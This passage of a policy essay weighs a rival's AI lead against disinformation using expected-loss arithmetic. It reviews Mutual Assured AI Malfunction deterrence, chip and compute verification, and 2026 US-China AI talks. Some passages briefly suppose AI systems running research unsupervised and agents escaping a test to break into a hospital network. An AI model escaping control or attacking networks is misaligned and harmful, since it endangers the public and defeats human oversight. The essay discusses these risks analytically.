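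Other accounts show that he was mainly worried about people using AI against the Party. He wrote of "hostile forces" that could wage "cognitive warfare" with deepfakes, generated text and social media bots, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a *New York Times* report, contrasts his article with the American debate about losing control of AI. In it, Kyle Chan gives the example of a fake video of Xi Jinping making an announcement, which might cause chaos before anyone could correct it.

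Chen, Beijing's security chief, also seems to consider manipulation at home a grave danger, but he does not separate it from the contest with the United States. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new threats to China's computer networks, and he warned that countries ahead in AI might monopolise industry standards. He called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", in the English translation by the blogger Cowhig (2026). For him, a rival's lead is dangerous partly because the rival could use it to unsettle China from within.

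Chen also differs from Hogue in what he wants to protect, which is one party's hold on power rather than Canadians' ability to govern themselves. True reports of official corruption could threaten that hold as much as false ones. The tighter control he recommends would also give his ministry more authority. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) accurately presents the article to foreign readers as a call for orderly regulation, but gives its political purpose little prominence.

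Chinese leaders also talk about losing control of AI. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi had mentioned the risk in a speech in July and that Beijing was closely watching incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. An unnamed American official told the newspaper that Chen's article reflects private thinking in Xi's government. It may, but the article is much better evidence that Beijing fears hostile propaganda than that it fears superintelligence.

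### Comparing the expected losses

None of these rankings measures how much worse one threat is than the other. One way to compare them is to multiply the chance of each harm by its size, which gives the expected loss. All the numbers in the example below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a government estimates that a rival has a 30% chance of building advanced AI first in the next ten years, and that being first would then have a 5% chance of being decisive. It sets the loss from permanent subjection at 1,000. It also sees a 90% chance that disinformation and interference will do serious but temporary harm, with a loss of 10.

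- Rival first: 0.3 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 15
- Disinformation and interference: 0.9 × 10 = 9

The rival ranks first, even though the government puts the chance of subjection at only 1.5% and considers it almost certain that disinformation will do harm. The order flips if the chance that being first is decisive falls below 3%. At 3%, the expected loss from the rival is 0.3 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 9, the same as from disinformation, and at 2% it is 6.

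So far the example has treated the harm at home as temporary. People who consider it the greater threat think it might also lead to the breakdown of democracy. Suppose the harm from that breakdown is 500, half the harm from subjection, because countries have sometimes recovered from it. Democracies also break down for other reasons, so the example should count only the risk that disinformation and interference add. Each percentage point of added risk adds 5 to the expected harm.

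| Chance that being first is decisive | Added chance of democratic breakdown | Loss from rival | Loss at home | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 15 | 9 | Rival |
| 2% | 0 | 6 | 9 | Home |
| 5% | 1% | 15 | 14 | Rival |
| 5% | 2% | 15 | 19 | Home |
| 10% | 2% | 30 | 19 | Rival |

The rival ranks first when 300*d* is greater than 9 + 500*b*, where *d* is the chance that being first is decisive and *b* is the added chance of breakdown. This means *d* has to exceed 3% if *b* is zero, and about 6.3% if *b* is 2%.

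Two reasonable people could easily disagree by more than that. One might point out that followers have stayed within about a year of the leader and that nuclear deterrence would probably survive such a gap, and put *d* at 1%. Another might expect an intelligence explosion and put it at 20%. The expected loss from the rival would then range from 3 to 60. The chance of breakdown, *b*, is just as uncertain, because studies of single elections have found little effect but could not have detected slow damage. If *b* is between 0 and 3%, the expected loss at home is between 9 and 24. Since the two ranges overlap, the calculation cannot settle which threat is greater, but people can use it to identify which beliefs they disagree about.

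The size of the losses is also open to dispute. If the loss from subjection is set at 2,000 instead of 1,000, the chance that being first is decisive has to exceed only 1.5% for the rival to rank first in the simplest case. Anyone who can set the loss as high as they like can put almost any threat at the top, however unlikely. Loss of control would then rank very high too, so a government that uses this method to justify racing cannot ignore the danger that racing creates.

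### Timing, permanence and what effort can achieve

For a government deciding what to do next, the total harm from each threat may matter less than when that harm would come, whether anyone could undo it, and how far extra effort would reduce it.

Disinformation is the nearer danger, but the AI race may still come first if preparing for it takes long enough. Election rules can change in months, while building power stations and chip plants and training skilled engineers takes years. But evidence about the size and value of a lead in AI is improving quickly, so where a decision can wait, a government will probably make a better one later. Waiting helps less with disinformation, because protections adopted after an election come too late for that election.

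Permanence is easy to count twice. The harm from subjection is set at 1,000 in the example largely because it would last, so multiplying that figure by a small probability and then ranking subjection higher because it is permanent would count permanence twice. But permanence also removes the chance to learn from a mistake, which is a good reason to spend somewhat more on preventing permanent harms than the totals suggest. This applies to a rival's victory, to loss of control, and to democratic breakdown if those who took power could keep it.

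The priorities can reverse when a government decides where to spend additional money. Suppose another $1 billion would cut the rival's chance of being first from 30% to 29.5%. With the original numbers, that would reduce the expected loss by 0.25. If the same money would prevent a twentieth of the harm from disinformation, it would reduce the expected loss by 0.45. The government should then spend the money on disinformation, even though it is the smaller threat.

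There is some reason to think real budgets look like this. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, so another billion would have added less than 1%. The State Department's office against foreign manipulation cost a little over $50 million a year before Rubio closed it, so a billion dollars would fund it for about 20 years. But nobody has shown how much harm the office prevented, and Rubio thought it also caused harm. Money is also a poor measure of what a government can do about a rival. Enforcing a ban on chip smuggling costs little compared with a data centre and might affect the lead more.

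Some efforts to counter these threats make things worse. Warnings about fakes may teach people to distrust true reports, and officials who police falsehoods may silence critics. Speeding up AI leaves less time for safety and can prompt a rival to speed up too, which would cancel part of the gain. Suppose that an American crash programme raised the chance of losing control of AI by one percentage point, and that losing control would also mean a loss of 1,000. The programme would add 10 to the expected loss, and to offset that it would have to cut the rival's chance of being first from 30% to 10%. If it cut that chance by less, the country would be worse off, even though the rival's victory ranked as the greater threat.

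## Whether rivals could slow down together or deter each other

If a government fears a rival's AI but doubts that a crash programme would help, it can threaten to wreck the rival's project or agree with the rival that both will hold back. Either option could work between unfriendly governments, but only if each knows roughly what is happening in the other's data centres.

### Deterrence by sabotage

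Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed the best-known version of the threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one great power were building AI that could dominate another, the other would disable the project. If every government knows this, none has much reason to seek dominance, because rivals would stop the attempt before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

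If Chinese intelligence learned that an American company had set thousands of AI systems to design their own successors without supervision, Beijing might first demand that the work stop. If it continued, Chinese hackers might secretly corrupt the training, then openly attack the data centres. Finally, Beijing might threaten to bomb them. Each step would delay the project and give Washington a chance to back down. Washington would have the same options against a Chinese project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count this as racing, since both sides slow down.

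Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. A government that took it as a recommendation would deliberately leave its own data centres exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend it as both. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, and that agreed warnings and steps would make the temptation less dangerous.

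### Seeing the project and drawing the line

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes its main objection to MAIM that a state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might spread training over many sites or put it underground, and that even an open project is hard for a rival to judge. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, David Abecassis points out that developers themselves often can't predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. They can also improve a model considerably after training it. When developers don't know how capable a model will be, a rival can't find out by spying on them.

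Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to admit inspectors. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state must know about a dangerous project before it can credibly threaten it, and the inspections were supposed to provide that knowledge. The state could threaten other targets, such as power stations or ports, but that would be closer to blackmail. The plan is not entirely circular, though, because satellites show where the largest data centres are. A government could demand access to a particular one and treat a refusal as a warning sign.

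It would also have to decide what it was looking for, because AI improves gradually and a dangerous advance would be harder to recognize than a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a threshold of fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design the next generation without people. But if AI did 60% of a laboratory's research in spring, 75% in summer and 90% in winter, no month would stand out as the time to attack. Abecassis also fears that this threshold comes too late, since the final stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

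They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, so the uncertainty is about how America would respond. With automated research, a rival might not know that there was anything to respond to.

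### Whether an attack would work

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is currently easy to sabotage. Its data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a determined state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Interrupting an AI project is easier than ending it, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotage each other's AI, which has slowed progress but never stopped it. He admits the sample is small.

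A delay can still be worthwhile. If the United States is six months ahead and Chinese sabotage delays it by four, its lead shrinks to two months, which may be all China wanted. If American sabotage then delays China by four months as well, the lead returns to six months and both countries reach the next level four months later than they otherwise would. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending MAIM, argues that stealing a model is also a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap.

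Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even against a rival who refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protection, might choose less alarming methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored every warning. Abecassis doubts that this is enough. He argues that a state that believes it is about to gain permanent dominance will accept a delay, so the other side would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

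### Whether the two sides could control the escalation

Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could encourage that choice by threatening massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. It would appeal to Americans unwilling to give up the chance of winning.

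Better protection could itself be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if the projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote an early critique, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubted that either side could hit enough targets, and they feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government studied the other with near-paranoia and could easily misread what it saw. They also pointed out that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could probably block the attack, so the threat of attack would give states a reason to work quickly and in secret.

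Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair point about fear and misjudgement but a less convincing one about haste and secrecy, because a standing threat of attack gives a government another reason to rush and to hide its work.

Mazarr's other objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM relies on first strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare their idea with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike Iran, both the United States and China have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

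Mazarr would rather have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also disperse and protect its data centres, stay near the front in AI, watch China's progress carefully and prepare society for AI-enabled attacks. This resembles the plan by Frelinger and Mueller described earlier. He thinks that superintelligence will come through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment will look like the last chance to act. If he is right, MAIM addresses a crisis that is unlikely to arise. But if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, a promise not to attack would come under severe strain just when it mattered. Hiding and dispersing data centres would also make it harder for the two countries to agree on limits later, because inspectors would have more trouble finding the computers they need to count.

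### Limiting AI by agreement

Governments could limit how many advanced chips each country has, how much computing goes into training any one model, or what AI systems may do, such as research on their successors. Chips are the easiest to count because they are physical objects. How they are used is much harder to check but more directly tied to the danger.

An agreement would probably start with a register that tracks chips from the factory to the data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location checks as one possible measure. A chip could answer a timed signal from a trusted computer nearby. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second would prove that the chip was less than 150 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Malaysia to China would be too far from the computer to reply in time.

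Inspectors would then have to learn what the chips had been used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a full record of how the training was done. Inspectors could rerun small parts of the training and check whether the results matched the snapshots. Companies and governments would worry about revealing secrets, which is one reason Hendrycks and Khoja suggest having AI help with inspections. An automated inspector might report only whether a site had kept to the rules, though both sides would have to trust its software.

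Suppose rivals banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report to the government. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, while a hidden store of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore miss the small store and still enforce the ban.

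This gets harder as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

| Years after the ban begins | Computing needed for the same performance | Time needed by 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ operations | about 8 years |
| 2 | one eighth as much | about 1 year |
| 4 | one sixty-fourth as much | about 45 days |

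Law-abiding developers would benefit from the same improvements, so a fixed limit would allow better models every year. To hold capability steady, governments would have to halve the limit every eight months, and it would soon cover ordinary companies and universities. But the eight-month estimate comes from years of unrestricted research. A ban on large training runs would probably slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need computing to test their ideas. An agreement on computing is therefore best seen as a way to gain some years, and governments would need a plan for using them.

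Limits on training also do not cover one of Hendrycks and colleagues' worries, thousands of AI systems doing research around the clock. These systems use a great deal of computing, but they are copies of a finished model, and from outside their work may look much like answering customers' questions.

A government tempted to cheat on an agreement to slow down would weigh what it could gain against the risk of getting caught. If secret work would bring a gain of 100 and discovery a loss of 50, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of discovery exceeds two thirds. If the gain is 1,000, the chance of discovery must exceed 95% to deter cheating. The belief that superintelligence would be decisive therefore makes an agreement more valuable but also harder to enforce. Faster development also makes enforcement harder, because inspectors have less time to find a secret project. With a 10% chance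 of finding one each month, they would catch 72% of projects that last a year but only 27% of those that last three months.

### The treaty that limited missile defences

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as a parallel to MAIM. The treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors at each, and two years later they reduced the limit to one site. Both governments chose to stay vulnerable because an effective shield on one side would have made the other fear a first strike. MAIM depends on similar reasoning about data centres.

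The two governments checked on each other largely by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit one. The Soviet government denied any violation for years, then admitted it in 1989. The treaty survived this serious case of cheating partly because the radar took years to build and the Americans could see it long before it was ready.

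A data centre is also visible from orbit. Analysts could work out the radar's purpose from its position and the direction it faced, but they can't tell from a photograph of a data centre what its chips are doing. Interceptors also had almost no civilian use, so neither country gave up new medicines or customers by limiting them. Limiting AI would mean giving up both, and it would bind private companies with strong reasons to resist.

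Either country could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002 to build defences against smaller powers. A missile shield takes much longer than six months to build, but many estimates put the entire American lead in AI at about six months.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two agreed to begin new talks on AI.

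In July, China promoted a much wider forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, had proposed in Shanghai a year earlier. Li had warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies. The organisation may help China win support in countries that want access to the technology, but it could do little to slow American laboratories unless the United States took part.

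The bilateral talks moved faster in September. American and Chinese teams discussed AI alongside trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though China's statement still called the talks an AI dialogue.

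The incident channel could be useful even if the two sides agree on nothing else. If AI agents escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might take it for an attack. A quick call explaining what happened, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation. The call would help only if the American company running the test noticed the escape and told its government in time.

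According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that when the leaders met again in Shenzhen, he wanted the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He did not propose any limit on development.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human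 control of military SI*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is a general aim more than a rule for armies.

It is less clear whether the officials' dialogue met by the November deadline. Bessent presented the military understanding as a major achievement of the trip and attributed it to the leaders' meeting. Neither government has announced a limit on computing, training or automated research.

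The military understanding would also be hard to check. Nobody has publicly defined a "major" operation, and an outsider can't see whether an officer studied a machine's recommendation or approved it within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the limits were clear. He added that China's army wants AI partly to decide faster than its opponents, which gives it a reason to keep human review short.

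Competition continued throughout. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Calls to slow down, and why governments refuse

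In July 2026 the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for AI development to slow down. Amodei used nearly the same phrase for his own proposals two months later. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, bought an advertisement in 2025 urging Trump to win the AI war. But on 22 November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence, and urged researchers to leave their "default path". VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

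Trump refuses mostly because he wants to preserve the American lead. At the Shenzhen summit he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation", calling the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed watching. Bessent also gives a security reason, saying that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that a technological lead is the best defence against them.

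These reasons are stronger against slowing down alone than against slowing down with China. If both countries slowed by the same amount, the American lead in months would stay the same. But Trump's objection to outside regulation would still apply, and a joint slowdown would still mean losing whatever benefits faster AI would have brought.

Beijing talks more readily about risk and international rules, but it has not offered to slow AI development either. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and Chinese officials regard American chip controls as an example. An equal percentage cut in computing power would preserve America's advantage, while an equal ceiling would require the United States to give up far more. China has refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons on the ground that its arsenal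 is much smaller. It may well make the same argument about chips until it has more of them, and by then Washington may be less willing to agree.

### What other countries can do

An agreement that depended on chips would have to include more countries than the two rivals. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan make most of the essential machines, materials and chips, so their records would be the best starting point for a register of chips. Abecassis would base deterrence on limits on advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, because those are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. This would make the chipmaking countries indispensable. Including Taiwan would be diplomatically difficult because Beijing claims the island and would not accept its government as a party to a treaty, so Taiwanese companies might have to report through some other body.

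This influence is temporary. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign suppliers' records will cover a smaller share of its supply, and inspectors will need to visit Chinese factories.

Countries that host data centres can act without waiting for the great powers. Malaysia, for example, could require operators to identify the companies that rent large numbers of chips and to record how much computing power those companies use. A host would lose business if its neighbours didn't adopt the same rule, so Southeast Asian governments would do better to adopt it together. Other countries can host talks between the rivals. In 2025 Singapore brought together American and Chinese researchers, among others, to agree on priorities for AI safety research, which didn't require either side to give up any computing power.

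Other countries can also upset an agreement between the two leaders. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stopping or stealing a rival's superintelligence. Russia's fears matter because it has thousands of nuclear warheads. American allies would have reason to worry too, because they would share the consequences if an American company lost control of its system.

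### Whether an agreement could cover interference

A limit on computing would do almost nothing about disinformation, because anyone can already download a model good enough to produce it. Rivals would need to make separate promises not to interfere in each other's affairs, and these would be harder to define because the two sides describe the threat differently. American officials mean covert operations by foreign states. Chen Yixin's "hostile forces" could include foreign broadcasters and activists who publish true reports about the Party, and no American government could promise to silence them.

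Governments can make narrow promises not to interfere, but they can keep the exact promise and still interfere in other ways. Xi reportedly told Biden in November 2023 that China would not interfere in the 2024 presidential election. American intelligence officials later judged that China was staying out of the presidential contest but trying to influence races for Congress. A ban on faking the other country's leaders or tampering with voting systems would at least define the forbidden act clearly. It would still be hard to prove who had broken it, especially if a government worked through a private firm or local sympathisers.

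The incident channel is a more practical place to start. If a fake video showed Trump announcing an attack on Chinese ships, or Xi announcing a blockade of Taiwan, the government whose leader was faked could use the channel to tell the other within minutes. Both governments have an interest in this, and neither would have to change its views on censorship or free speech. A government might lie about a real video, so the other would also have to check evidence such as whether any ships had moved. The channel also wouldn't help voters deceived by their own politicians, because there would be no foreign government to contact.
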